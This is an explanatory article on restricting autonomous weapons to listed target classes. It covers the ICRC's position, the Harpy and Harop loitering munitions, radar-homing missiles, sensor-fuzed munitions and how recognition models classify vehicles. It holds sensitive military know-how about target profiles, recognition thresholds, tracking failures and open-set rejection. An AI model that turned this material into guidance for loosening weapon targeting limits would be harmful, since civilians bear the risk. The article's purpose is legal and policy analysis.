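# Limiting autonomous weapons to listed classes of military targets, such as radars and armoured vehicles

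## What does it mean to limit an autonomous weapon to a class of targets?

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The best-known example, according to Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended warships against incoming missiles since 1980. Newer kinds include some loitering munitions, expendable armed drones that circle over an area until a target appears. Most autonomous weapons now in service attack a narrow range of targets, such as missiles, military radars and warships.

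A target-class limit is a rule that an autonomous weapon may attack only listed kinds of objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty to impose this limit on every autonomous weapon that the treaty does not ban outright.

### What sets the weapon off

The ICRC's 2026 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". Engaging a target means applying force to it. People still choose the weapon, the place and the moment of launch. They also choose beforehand what the weapon will react to by setting a target profile, the generalised pattern of sensor readings that triggers an attack. The ICRC's examples are the shape of a type of military vehicle, its heat or radar signature, and its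 speed and direction.

Richard Moyes explained the idea in *Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons. A gunner who shells a crossroads applies force to a "where and when", because a person has judged that the target is there at that moment. An autonomous weapon applies force to a "what". Its user sets the area and the period, but does not know which object will set the weapon off, or exactly where and when. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) points out that this is also the attraction, because such a weapon can react faster than a person and work where the enemy has cut off communications.

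A profile only approximates the targets its designers had in mind. A landmine meant for soldiers reacts to weight, so a farmer or a cow will set it off too. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that reacts to the heat of vehicle engines. Its user may want to hit armoured vehicles, but civilian cars have warm engines too. A profile of one particular ship's sound, by contrast, will match hardly anything but that ship.

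Two rates measure how well a target profile works. The detection rate is the share of real listed targets that the weapon accepts. The false-alarm rate is the share of objects not on the list that it accepts. Suppose 100 tanks and 1,000 other vehicles pass a weapon that may attack only tanks. If the weapon accepts 90 of the tanks and 20 of the other vehicles, its detection rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 2%.

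A recognition model is trained software that assigns objects in sensor images to classes. Weapons that use one typically give each object a score for each class, and treat the object as belonging to a listed class if its score for that class is above a threshold. If the makers raise the threshold, the weapon in the trial might accept only 5 of the other vehicles, but perhaps only 75 of the tanks. Moyes describes the same trade-off for every kind of profile, because narrow ones miss real targets and crude ones include things that nobody meant to attack.

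### Searching for a class, or locking on to a chosen object

A weapon is autonomous in this sense only if it picks the individual object to attack, so many guided missiles that use sensors do not qualify. The ICRC excludes weapons that merely "lock on" to a target that a person has already picked.

In one of Sari's examples, a crew fires a radar-homing missile at a particular air-defence radar. The missile uses the radar's emissions to improve its aim, but it does not select the target. In another example, the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, flies to an area and searches for any radar that is transmitting. It compares the signals it detects with a stored library of hostile ones and attacks a match without anyone confirming the choice, even if the people who launched it did not know that the radar existed.

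The hardware can be the same in both cases. Sari notes that a missile becomes more like the Harpy if its crew widens the release settings so that it may attack any member of a class inside a search area.

A weapon limited to a class of targets can therefore still be autonomous. The chair of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has negotiated on these weapons in Geneva, made this point in September 2026, shortly before the group adopted its final report. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he treated the target as a human choice when military personnel had themselves identified a particular formation, but not when the weapon determined what to attack within a category.

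The ICRC treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Sari excludes them from the category because a mine reacts to whatever touches or approaches it without comparing possible targets, and he reports that many in the expert group agree. The ICRC's approach is more useful for thinking about class limits, because a mine has a target profile, and historically the profiles of landmines have largely been too broad.

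When an autonomous weapon searches for a target, people have judged only what kind of object it may attack, and they did so before anyone knew which object that would be. A crew firing at a chosen radar, by contrast, is acting on someone's judgement about that particular radar.

### Attack nothing unless it is on the list

A target-class limit works as a whitelist, so the weapon may attack only the kinds of object on the list. The opposite design is a list of forbidden targets, such as ambulances and school buses, with permission to attack other things that look like targets. The two differ most over objects that nobody thought about. A combine harvester, for example, is unlikely to be on either list, so the weapon should leave it alone under the whitelist but could attack it under the other design if it looked like a target.

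A weapon with a whitelist will not attack a tank it fails to recognise, but a weapon with a forbidden list may destroy an ambulance it fails to recognise. Moyes points out that many types of vehicle serve as ambulances and that their markings are harder to see in some conditions than in others.

He also objects on legal grounds. The law presumes that things are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, but a forbidden list protects only what the sensors can identify as protected. Civilians would then have to make themselves recognisable. Commanders might also feel freer to attack places they know little about, trusting the machine to recognise what it must not attack.

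Some exclusions seem manageable to Moyes, such as having a ship's missile defence stop firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. His reasons are that the setting is controlled and aircraft are fairly easy to identify. Designers can add such exclusions on top of a whitelist. He suggests that commanders should then assess the danger to civilians as though the exclusions did not work.

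The whitelist also has a weakness, because in practice it protects only objects that do not match the profile of a listed target. If a bus matches the profile of a tank, leaving buses off the list does not protect it.

### Where the limit sits

Designers can build the limit into the sensor, because a weapon can react only to what it measures. If its only targeting sensor is a radio receiver, a lorry that transmits nothing cannot trigger an attack, whatever software the weapon runs. To remove this limit, the manufacturer or a well-equipped workshop has to fit and test different hardware. The limit is coarse, however, because civilian ships and airports also use radar.

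The limit can also be set in software, as a list of permitted target classes and a confidence threshold for identifying them. A camera captures everything on a road, so only the list and the threshold prevent the weapon from attacking civilian traffic. Anyone with the right access can add a class or lower the threshold between flights without changing how the weapon looks from outside. Depending on the design, the manufacturer, the armed force's programmers or the unit that loads the mission data may have that access.

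The ICRC reads the law as requiring a state to carry out a new legal review when a software change affects how a weapon selects or attacks targets. Each state conducts its own reviews, so outsiders may never learn of the change. Moyes would accept new target profiles between uses if the state has approved them and the commander understands them. He would prohibit profiles that change during use, for instance through onboard machine learning, because the weapon would no longer be the one the commander had assessed.

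Finally, the limit can be an order to the user to launch the weapon only against tanks. A commander can easily issue, loosen or cancel such an order, and a soldier can disobey it. The order doesn't change the weapon, so it has to work through the user's choice of when and where to launch. A weapon that reacts to any warm engine will attack only tanks if the user launches it where tanks are the only vehicles. If a civilian car then drives into the area, the order doesn't protect it unless someone can still call off the weapon.

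These arrangements can reinforce each other. In the Harpy, a sensor detects radar emissions, a library narrows them to hostile ones, and the user decides where to send the weapon.

### Four ways to be a military objective

Deciding which kinds of object to list usually starts with the legal term "military objective". Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, a military objective must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian.

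An object is a military objective by nature if its intrinsic character is military, as with a tank. A hill can become a military objective by location if holding it matters to the fighting. Purpose refers to intended future use, so a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross can qualify before they start crossing. Use refers to an object's current function, so a hotel qualifies while troops are staying there.

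A tank is a military object wherever it goes, but a hotel occupied by troops stops being a military target when they leave. Designers can describe a tank as a pattern of shape and heat, but no such pattern identifies "a bridge the enemy intends to cross". These differences are largely why the ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

### One road, three lists

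Imagine a loitering munition with a camera above a country road. Below it are an enemy tank, an army lorry, a civilian lorry of the same make and a soldier on foot. If recognition were perfect, three different lists would give these results:

| Object on the road | Tanks only | Military vehicles | Anything military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| Army lorry | Leave alone | Attack | Attack |
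| Civilian lorry | Leave alone | Leave alone | Depends on what it is doing |
| Soldier | Leave alone | Leave alone | Attack, unless wounded, surrendering or otherwise protected |

A tanks-only list is the easiest for the recognition model to apply, since few civilian vehicles have a turret and a gun. But the weapon will not attack an army lorry, even if it is full of shells. Maya Brehm, in another 2019 paper for Article 36, cites the ICRC's observation that weapons aimed at objects can kill the people inside or near them. The tank's crew will probably die, and so may a soldier or villager standing next to it, because the list limits only what the weapon aims at and the blast extends beyond the target.

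If the target class is "military vehicles", the weapon has to distinguish a military lorry from a civilian one of the same make. The ICRC warns of nearly the same case, in which a weapon meant for utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers may well strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. The setting can determine whether the launch is lawful. In the ICRC's view, launching a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could foreseeably trigger it.

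A target list that consists of "anything military" names a legal conclusion rather than a kind of object. If the enemy requisitions a civilian lorry to carry soldiers to the front, the lorry is a military objective while it is used that way and a civilian object again afterwards, though it may look the same from above throughout.

Soldiers are even harder to identify as valid targets. The ICRC notes that a man laying down his weapon to surrender and a man about to shoulder it can produce similar sensor readings. Brehm adds that detecting a firearm is not enough to make the person holding it a valid target. The ICRC would prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people. Small differences in wording can move a rule from one column of the table to another. For example, the expert group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to restricting use to "military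 objects", which is broad enough to include the requisitioned lorry.

### Area, time and number of attacks

The same draft listed limits on types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements as ways to keep a weapon's effects within what its users can anticipate. In *Operationalising human control*, published by Grounded Curiosity, ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina also groups limits on target type with limits on time and space. She adds controls on the surroundings, such as keeping civilians out, and supervision by people who can intervene.

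The class limit determines what may trigger an attack, while limits on area and time restrict how many objects the weapon encounters, each of which could be mistaken for a target. Area and time also affect how much the user knows, because information about a large area is less detailed and goes out of date over time. A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage but does not make any single attack more accurate. Moyes observes that even for a weapon with one warhead, the chance of hitting a military vehicle can depend on how many civilian vehicles are nearby.

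A strict limit of one kind can partly make up for a loose limit of another, so a crude target profile may be tolerable in a small area with no civilians. Even a good profile may be inadequate over a busy motorway. The ICRC holds that, before activating a weapon, users must judge the lawfulness of every strike it could make across the whole area and period. That is feasible for a weapon with one warhead that is limited to tanks and searches for twenty minutes over two kilometres of road that a scout has just watched. It is not feasible for forty drones searching a province all night with the same target list, because nobody could predict what would pass beneath them.

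## How do radar-homing weapons keep to radars?

A radar detects aircraft by sending out radio pulses and picking up the echoes, so it gives away its position whenever it is working. An anti-radiation missile's seeker is a radio receiver that guides the missile to the source of the signal. Air forces wanted such weapons to counter surface-to-air missiles, which rely on radar and had brought down more than 200 American aircraft in Vietnam alone, according to Kelsey Atherton's *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* (Brookings).

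The Harpy is a drone that carries this kind of seeker and can search for hours. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) started work on it in the 1980s. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) lists China, India, South Korea and Turkey among the buyers. The Harpy is the clearest example of a weapon whose sensor itself limits it to one class of target.

### From launch to dive

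A crew launches the Harpy from a canister on a lorry or a ship. IAI advertises that they can do so "without prior intelligence on the target's location". They still have to choose an area for it to loiter in and search, and they program a route or coordinates to take it there. They also decide beforehand which radar signals count as targets.

The Harpy then circles until it picks up a signal. Bode and Watts cite an advertised endurance of nine hours. Atherton says it can search for two and a half hours, perhaps referring to an earlier version, and compares this with the HARM, an American anti-radiation missile that flies for about four and a half minutes. Users therefore normally fire a HARM at a radar they have already detected, whereas a Harpy can attack a radar that arrives in the area hours after launch.

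When the seeker receives a signal, software compares it with stored information about radars. Types of radar differ in frequency, pulse length and other features, which armed forces record in emitter libraries. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a similar process on the F-16CJ, an American fighter that attacks air defences. The fighter's equipment analyses the incoming beams, identifies the radars and shows the pilot a ranked list. On the older F-4G, an officer in the back seat interpreted the waveforms and sounds and chose which radar to attack. The Harpy's software makes the comparison and acts on the result without showing it to anyone.

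Published accounts differ on how detailed the comparison is. Sari describes a library of hostile signals, while Bode and Watts mention only preset frequency bands. Matching a frequency band is a much cruder test, because many kinds of radar can share the same band. IAI's October 2025 brochure, *HARPY*, advertises attacks on "enemy radar targets" but doesn't explain how the weapon determines whose radar it has found.

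If the signal matches, the Harpy flies towards the source and dives on it. If the radar stops transmitting, the weapon can break off and go back to circling.

Some flights will end without the weapon finding a matching radar. According to Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, the crew of a newer version, the Harpy NG, can decide in advance whether it should then attack a secondary target or ditch in a set area. If the secondary target is a location, the seeker no longer limits the weapon to radars. Ditching is also risky because the crew must choose an area that will still be empty hours later.

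### Why a receiver is a stronger limit than a list

A lorry that transmits nothing can't trigger a Harpy, because the lorry doesn't affect the receiver's output. A badly set threshold might make the weapon react to random noise, but it would be no more likely to dive on the lorry than on an empty field.

Retraining the software can't change this, because training only affects how the software sorts the information it gets, and the receiver collects no information about silent objects. A camera does record the lorry, so retraining may change how the software sorts the image.

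This protection lasts only while the receiver is the sole sensor that can trigger an attack. The receiver restricts the weapon to objects that transmit on the frequencies it covers, which is a broader class than the enemy air-defence radars that commanders and lawyers have in mind. Narrowing the targets to those radars requires a library of radar signals or a set of frequency bands, and both are lists in software. Making the Harpy attack a different kind of radar therefore requires only new data, without the new hardware needed to make it react to silent objects.

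Manufacturers can loosen the hardware limit too. Watts and Bode report that the Harpy NG has a more sophisticated seeker, which detects a wider range of radar frequencies to keep up with more advanced air defences. But a receiver that covers more frequencies will probably also pick up more civilian transmitters, so the weapon relies more on its library to exclude them.

### Civil radars and friendly radars

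Airport, ship and weather radars share parts of the radio spectrum with military radars, so a weapon that checked only the frequency band could easily mistake one for the other. A weapon with a detailed library of radar signals should do better, because weather radars and missile-guidance radars transmit in different patterns.

A library can't distinguish between two identical radars, however. A naval patrol boat may carry the same commercial navigation radar as a fishing boat. If the library includes that radar, the fishing boat becomes a possible target. If it doesn't, the weapon won't attack the patrol boat. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, because both signals match the library equally well. If the radar is included, the user can protect fishing boats only by keeping the weapon away from waters where they sail. Some radars serve both civilian air traffic and air defence, which raises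 a legal question as well as a technical one.

A radar-homing weapon could also attack its own side's radars, because a signal can reveal the type of radar without revealing which side is operating it. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both had Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence systems when Russia invaded in 2022, so a target-list entry for an S-300 radar would have matched both sides' equipment.

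On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery about 30 miles south of Najaf locked its radar on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a HARM at the radar. The missile damaged the radar but caused no American casualties, according to a US Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reported that the battery was preparing to fire.

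It is less clear why the pilot took the Patriot for an enemy radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, confirmed in its public summary that the aircraft had fired on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". It examined this incident and two others in which Patriots had shot down allied aircraft, and noted that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes. It found that the electronic system for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones had performed very poorly, and that air-defence units shared too little information. Those findings help to explain why a Patriot might lock on to an American jet, but they don't explain the pilot's mistake, and the full report is classified.

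The pilots already distrusted the Patriots, one of which had shot down a British Tornado the day before, killing both crew members. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports the Air Force's position that the pilot didn't know the radar was a Patriot. It also quotes another F-16 pilot, who complained that the batteries kept locking on to friendly aircraft and was glad they had one fewer radar. His remark is evidence of the mood among the pilots, but it doesn't show what the pilot who fired the missile knew.

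The HARM worked as designed, since it homed in on a working military radar. A rule that permitted attacks on all military radars would have permitted this one. Because a pilot chose the target, the incident is evidence about homing on radars, not about a weapon selecting targets by itself. A Harpy with a library of Iraqi radars might have done better, because Iraq had no Patriots and the library would have left them out. A weapon that checked only the frequency band could still have attacked, and the library would not have helped if Iraq had also owned Patriots.

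### People near the antenna

An American defence official told AFP that the soldiers at the Patriot battery escaped injury because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the equipment (Dawn, *F-16 attacks Patriot radar*, 2003). They might have died in a system with a different layout, such as Russia's Tor, whose crew sits in the same vehicle as the radar.

A radio seeker receives the same signal whether or not people are near the radar. It therefore can't home in on people, but it also can't abort an attack when civilians are nearby. If the weapon has no camera and no link to an operator, the people who launch it must judge the danger to civilians beforehand for every place where a radar might appear. They may be able to do so with some confidence for a radar on a remote hilltop, but they would largely be guessing for a mobile radar that could park in a village at any time during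 a nine-hour flight.

### When the radar switches off

On the evening of 28 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an anti-radiation missile destroyed a house in a suburb of Sofia, Bulgaria. Nobody was hurt, and Bulgaria was not a party to the conflict. NATO spokesman Jamie Shea said the next day that a Yugoslav radar had locked on to a NATO jet, the jet had fired in self-defence, and the missile had strayed after the radar "was turned off" (CBS News, *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*).

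NATO's official explanation for the stray missile is that it lost the radar's signal, though the alliance was still investigating when Shea gave this account. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* quoted outside analysts who speculated that Yugoslav forces had provoked the shot near the border and then switched off the radar on purpose. They explained that without a signal to follow, the missile would have kept flying to the end of its range.

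The missile that landed in Sofia was one of several that strayed into Bulgaria. In a written answer, the British government counted six that had landed there since the conflict began (Hansard, *HL Deb 07 June 1999 vol 601 c141WA*, 1999). NATO had admitted that five came from its aircraft. The answer doesn't give the number of radar-homing missiles among the six, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate for them.

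The house in Sofia transmitted no signal, so the missile's seeker could not have selected it as a target. The missile still destroyed it, because a seeker limits what a missile can home in on but does not control where the missile lands after losing the signal.

A Harpy should be less prone to this kind of accident because it flies slowly and can go back to circling, whereas a HARM that has lost its target has to come down within minutes. Watts and Bode describe a similar function in the Chien Hsiang, a Taiwanese weapon that closely resembles the Harpy. Its developers say that after losing a signal it can loiter over more than 500 kilometres in case the radar comes back on. But breaking off a dive must become harder near the ground, and a radar may switch off in the last second. A weapon that resumes its search also has more time to come across another radar, including one its users didn't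 expect.

### Adding a camera

Switching off protects a radar from the Harpy, at least for a while. This partly suits the attacker, because a silent radar can't guide missiles at aircraft. But its crew can switch it on again once the danger has passed, or use it only in short bursts. IAI's Boaz Levy told Janes that the company designed the Mini Harpy, announced in 2019, for fast-moving targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time.

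An attacker who wants to hit a radar that isn't transmitting needs another sensor, most obviously a camera. IAI's Harop, which the company began developing in the late 1990s and unveiled in 2009, has daylight and infrared cameras, so it can attack objects that transmit nothing. The Mini Harpy has both cameras and a radio seeker.

| Weapon | Sensors for finding targets | Can it attack silent objects? | Human role after launch |
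|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Radio seeker | No | None required |
| Harop | Cameras | Yes | An operator picks the target on video and can call off the attack |
| Mini Harpy | Radio seeker and cameras | Yes | An operator, or "fully autonomous" as an option |

In April 2016, Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), citing an Azerbaijani defence website, lists six targets, which included air-defence systems but also artillery, a military runway and a bus full of volunteers. A weapon with only a radio seeker could not have homed in on the bus or the runway.

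Operators reportedly chose these targets, so the strikes are not evidence that a machine mistook a bus for something else. They show that a camera lets operators choose from a much wider range of targets. The main limit on what the Harop attacks is the operator's judgement.

Bode and Watts identify four points at which that operator can exercise control: setting the loitering area, redirecting the drone in flight, inspecting the target on video before authorising an attack, and breaking off the attack if the situation changes. IAI also advertises "autonomous platform operation" for the Harop, but in the mission it describes, the drone flies to the holding area by itself and the operator selects the target.

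Having an operator does not guarantee careful judgement. A 2023 post on the ICRC's blog warns that people under stress may trust a system's suggestions uncritically and may know too little about the situation to question them.

The human role is least clear for the Mini Harpy. Watts and Bode quote a report that it can attack transmitting targets fully autonomously with its radio seeker, but that a person guides it when it uses its camera against silent ones. This would preserve most of the Harpy's original limit, because only the radio seeker could trigger an attack without a person. IAI told Janes that operators keep control "up to the last moment" and can stop an attack at any stage.

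On its current product page, however, IAI lists "Man in the loop (MITL) or Fully Autonomous operation as an option" and doesn't say whether the autonomous option covers the camera. If it does, recognition software would have to keep the weapon away from buses and lorries, as the radio receiver did in the Harpy. Outsiders can't easily check this. Bode and Watts write that they could not verify when armed forces use the Harpy and Harop in autonomous or manual modes. The Harpy may not always operate alone, since around 2000 IAI developed a data link that would let an operator designate targets remotely.

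Few loitering munitions now have the Harpy's built-in restriction. Of the 24 in Watts and Bode's catalogue, only three are listed as anti-radiation systems, including the Harop. Eight are listed as anti-armour systems and thirteen as anti-personnel systems. Atherton thinks one way forward may be to restrict loitering munitions to their original use against air defences, but he expects broader limits to be difficult now that so many countries own these weapons.

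A rule of this kind would have to specify the sensor as well as the target. A drone with a camera could also be programmed to attack only radars, recognising them by the shape of their antennas, but nothing except its software would stop it from attacking other targets.

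## How do weapons recognise tanks and other vehicles?

A tank can fight without transmitting anything, so a weapon that searches for tanks has to measure something else, such as their heat, their outline or their appearance on camera. Older weapons compare sensor readings with a signature that engineers fixed in advance. Newer ones can use a recognition model trained on many labelled pictures. Engineers can usually work out what a fixed signature will match, but they have to test a trained model to find out.

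### The sound of a submarine

The CAPTOR was a US Navy anti-submarine mine, deployed from 1979, that held a homing torpedo in a capsule anchored to the seabed. Its sonar detected sound without emitting any. According to the VP-4 Association's *mk 60 captor mine*, a page by veterans of a US Navy patrol squadron, the mine's computer could distinguish submarines from ships by their acoustic signatures, the patterns of noise they make. The mine ignored surface ships and friendly submarines, and released the torpedo when a hostile submarine passed nearby.

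The Navy also adapted the torpedo to attack only submerged targets, so a fishing boat had some protection even if the computer misclassified its sound. The makers of the MU90, a French and Italian torpedo, added a similar safeguard by programming it not to operate above a certain depth, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting.

The wrong submarine could still match, because a neutral country's submarine might sound like a hostile one, or a friendly submarine's signature might be missing from the mine's library. Nobody could correct the library once the mine was in place, because mines of this kind could not then receive messages. Some shut down after a set number of weeks, while others stayed active until the battery ran out. When someone at the ICRC meeting asked about hospital ships, the speaker answered that well-developed target libraries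 would help to keep civilian ships safe. Another participant pointed out that the sea contains a growing number of civilian craft, including vehicles for scientific and industrial work. A depth limit doesn't protect those that work underwater.

A fixed signature also becomes outdated as the enemy's equipment changes. According to a National Academies Press survey of American mines, the CAPTOR mine was becoming obsolete and had been designed for the fast, deep-diving submarines of the 1970s.

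### The heat and outline of a vehicle

On land, the closest equivalents are sensor-fuzed munitions. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) describes how the German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS work. A gun crew fires a shell, which releases two smaller munitions over the target area. Each spins as it descends, so its sensors sweep the ground in a narrowing spiral. If the readings match a stored target profile, the munition fires a metal slug down at the vehicle's roof, where the armour is usually thinnest. If nothing matches, it destroys itself.

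The SMArt measures heat with infrared sensors and uses radar and a passive receiver at millimetre wavelengths. The BONUS also measures heat, and its Mk II version adds a laser that records the height and outline of objects below. The Mk II rejects anything that is too high, too low or too wide, or whose heat is outside the target profile. It should therefore reject a campfire because of its shape and a cold shed because it gives off too little heat.

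A bulldozer that has been working all day might pass tests for both heat and size, because it is warm and roughly as large as some armoured vehicles. An armoured ambulance built on a troop carrier's chassis would match even better. A parked tank that has cooled down might not match at all. Jenzen-Jones reports that recent munitions are better at distinguishing military from civilian vehicles, but that older ones still in service have only a limited ability to do so.

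These weapons depend heavily on where the gun crew aims them. A SMArt munition searches only while it is falling, and covers about 35,000 square metres, roughly five football pitches. In Iraq in 2003, the US Army fired 108 shells of a similar type, the SADARM, and destroyed 48 vehicles. Each shell carried two munitions, so most of the munitions hit nothing. This doesn't show how well they recognised vehicles, because a munition that found no match was supposed to destroy itself.

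A lawyer can ask which civilian vehicles match the height, width and heat in a profile of this kind, but a recognition model has no such short list of conditions to inspect. This matters because Moyes, in his paper for Article 36, proposes prohibiting weapons if people cannot effectively understand the conditions under which the weapons apply force. The ICRC wants a similar ban on weapons if users can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain how they function.

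### From camera image to attack

To train a recognition model, people collect pictures, draw a box around each object and label it. The training software then adjusts the model until its output mostly matches the labels. In a weapon limited to tanks, the finished model would perform one step in a longer sequence.

Suppose a drone films a road with a tank and a lorry on it. The software first marks the parts of the image that may contain an object. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of recognition in radar images, treats this detection stage as separate from classification, which assigns each object to a type. Some models do both at once. YOLO, a family popular for its speed, uses a single network to draw boxes around objects and estimate their classes.

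The model then scores each object against the classes from its training. The tank might score 92% for "tank" and the lorry 95% for "lorry". With a threshold of 80%, the software accepts both labels and compares them with the permitted list. Only "tank" is on the list, so the weapon does not attack the lorry. A tank half hidden by trees might score only 60%, so the weapon would not attack it either.

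Before attacking, the weapon has to follow the tank from one video frame to the next. Software does this by linking the boxes around the tank in successive frames, which is harder when the drone is moving. Kostiv, Adamovskyi and colleagues (2025) used combat footage from Ukraine to study this problem in *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage*. Their software processed about five frames per second to save computing power. At that rate, a vehicle's boxes in two successive frames may not overlap.

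One common failure is an identity switch, in which tracking software loses a vehicle and continues its track under another identity. Kostiv and colleagues compared several ways of training their tracker, and the best version still made 471 switches. They were studying surveillance, where a switch mainly makes the vehicle count wrong. In a weapon, a switch could transfer the label "tank" from a tank to the lorry next to it. To prevent this, designers can make the weapon classify the object again just before the attack.

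Some trackers also use two thresholds. They start a track only from high-scoring detections but continue it with lower-scoring ones, so they don't lose a vehicle that passes behind a tree. If a weapon worked this way, its threshold at the moment of attack could be lower than the one its users had approved.

The weapon attacks if the label, the score and the track all pass its checks. Otherwise it keeps searching. It compares the list only with the label assigned to the object, not with the object itself.

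### Objects that were not in the training pictures

Many models cannot label an object as "none of these". The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains that traditional methods put every object into one of the classes used in training. Researchers call this closed-set recognition.

*Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) describes MSTAR, a standard collection of radar images for testing recognition models, which covers ten types of military vehicle. A closed-set model can only assign labels it was trained on. If a weapon used such a model, trained only on ten types of military vehicle, it would have to label a farm tractor as one of those ten.

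A threshold may not prevent this, because of the way many models calculate their scores. The network produces a raw score for each class, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 100%:

share of a class = e^(its raw score) ÷ the sum of e^(raw score) over all ten classes

Each class's share depends only on the differences between raw scores. Suppose a real T-72, a Soviet-designed tank, gets a raw score of 10 for "T-72" and 6 for each of the other nine classes, which gives "T-72" a share of 86%. If the tractor gets 1 for "T-72" and −3 for each of the others, its share for "T-72" is also 86%, even though all its raw scores are far lower. Both would pass an 80% threshold for being identified as a T-72.

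Many detection models score each class separately, so an unfamiliar object can get a low score for all of them. This makes misidentification less likely, but the object can still get a high score for a class it doesn't belong to.

Models trained on civilian pictures have the opposite gap. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on military footage in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. Most had been trained on a collection of everyday pictures with classes such as car, bus, boat and train, but none for tanks. The researchers counted these labels as "vehicle", so a model could get credit for finding a T-72 even if it labelled the tank a train. This was reasonable in a test of whether the models could find vehicles. In a weapon with only military classes, the same kind of mistake would mean labelling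 a tractor as a military vehicle and treating it as a target.

The most direct remedy is to train the model on many civilian vehicles as well, so that it has a better label for the tractor. The model should have many more classes than the weapon is allowed to attack. Suitable pictures are becoming easier to find. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a large collection of radar images, contains many more kinds of civilian vehicle than earlier collections. It also includes partly hidden and off-centre vehicles, whereas most earlier collections centred their targets. But no collection can include every object that might be on a road in wartime.

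### Models that can answer "unknown"

*Known Meets Unknown* (2025) defines open-set recognition as classifying objects from the known classes correctly while rejecting everything else as one additional class, "unknown". A weapon limited to listed target classes should not attack an object classified as "unknown", just as it should not attack one from a known class that is not on the list.

Many methods rely on distance. A model turns each object into a list of numbers, and objects of the same class get similar numbers, so they form a cluster. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) uses this to sort drones by their radio signals. The method measures how far a new signal is from the centre of each cluster, allowing for the cluster's spread. It labels the signal "unknown" if the distance to the nearest centre exceeds the limit for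 that class, which is the average distance of the class's known members plus three standard deviations.

A weapon could apply the same method to vehicles. If known tanks are on average 2 units from the centre of their cluster, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit is 3.5. A tractor at a distance of 5 is unknown, even if "tank" is the nearest class. If the distances follow a bell curve, this limit rejects only about one real tank in 740. But it doesn't control how many other objects are mistaken for tanks, because the calculation uses only known tanks. For example, a bulldozer at a distance of 3.2 would count as a tank.

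*Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (2026) lists several alternatives. One is to have a model reconstruct the picture and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign that the object is unfamiliar. Another is to train the model on artificial examples of unknown objects. A third is to set the boundary of each known class statistically, using its most extreme members. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* reports that a method of this third kind rejected unknown images, and many deliberately misleading ones, that an ordinary network would have misclassified.

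Better training on the known classes seems to help too. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) cites an earlier finding that models which are more accurate on known classes also tend to be better at rejecting unknown ones. However, this correlation across models does not show how likely a particular model is to reject a bulldozer. Overconfidence about unknown objects was still a research problem in 2025, and is the subject of *Known Meets Unknown*. Results for plankton or radio signals are also weak evidence about civilian vehicles seen from a drone. A weapon's makers would have to measure its rejection rate on vehicles they had kept out of the training pictures.

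A weapon that rejects more unknown objects also misses more real targets, such as a tank with unfamiliar equipment on its roof. A commander whose weapons miss targets this way has a reason to ask for a looser limit.

### Vehicle, tank, T-72, enemy T-72

A recognition model might label the same object "vehicle", "tank" or "T-72". "Vehicle" is the easiest label to assign but the least useful for a target-class limit, because it also covers civilian vehicles such as buses. "Tank" fits the limit much better. "T-72" is narrower still, but the model needs a clearer image and more training examples to distinguish a T-72 from similar tanks.

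Researchers have worked at several of these levels. Kostiv and colleagues sorted the vehicles in their footage into three groups: heavily armoured, lightly armoured or unarmoured, and trucks. The first group combines tanks with artillery and air-defence systems, all of which are military equipment. The second includes militarised cars, so a list that permitted attacks on this group could put ordinary cars of the same make at risk. Good images make finer classes possible. One collection of radar images from a Chinese satellite separates types of airliner, such as the Airbus A220 and the Boeing 737.

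Narrower classes can also make a model's confidence look lower than it is. Suppose an object scores 45% for "T-72", 40% for "T-64" and 10% for "T-80", all of them tanks. No single score reaches a threshold of 80%, but together they add up to 95% for "tank". If every type of tank is on the list, the software can use the combined score, and confusing one type with another does no harm to civilians. The confusion may endanger friendly troops, however, if only one of the two armies uses T-64s.

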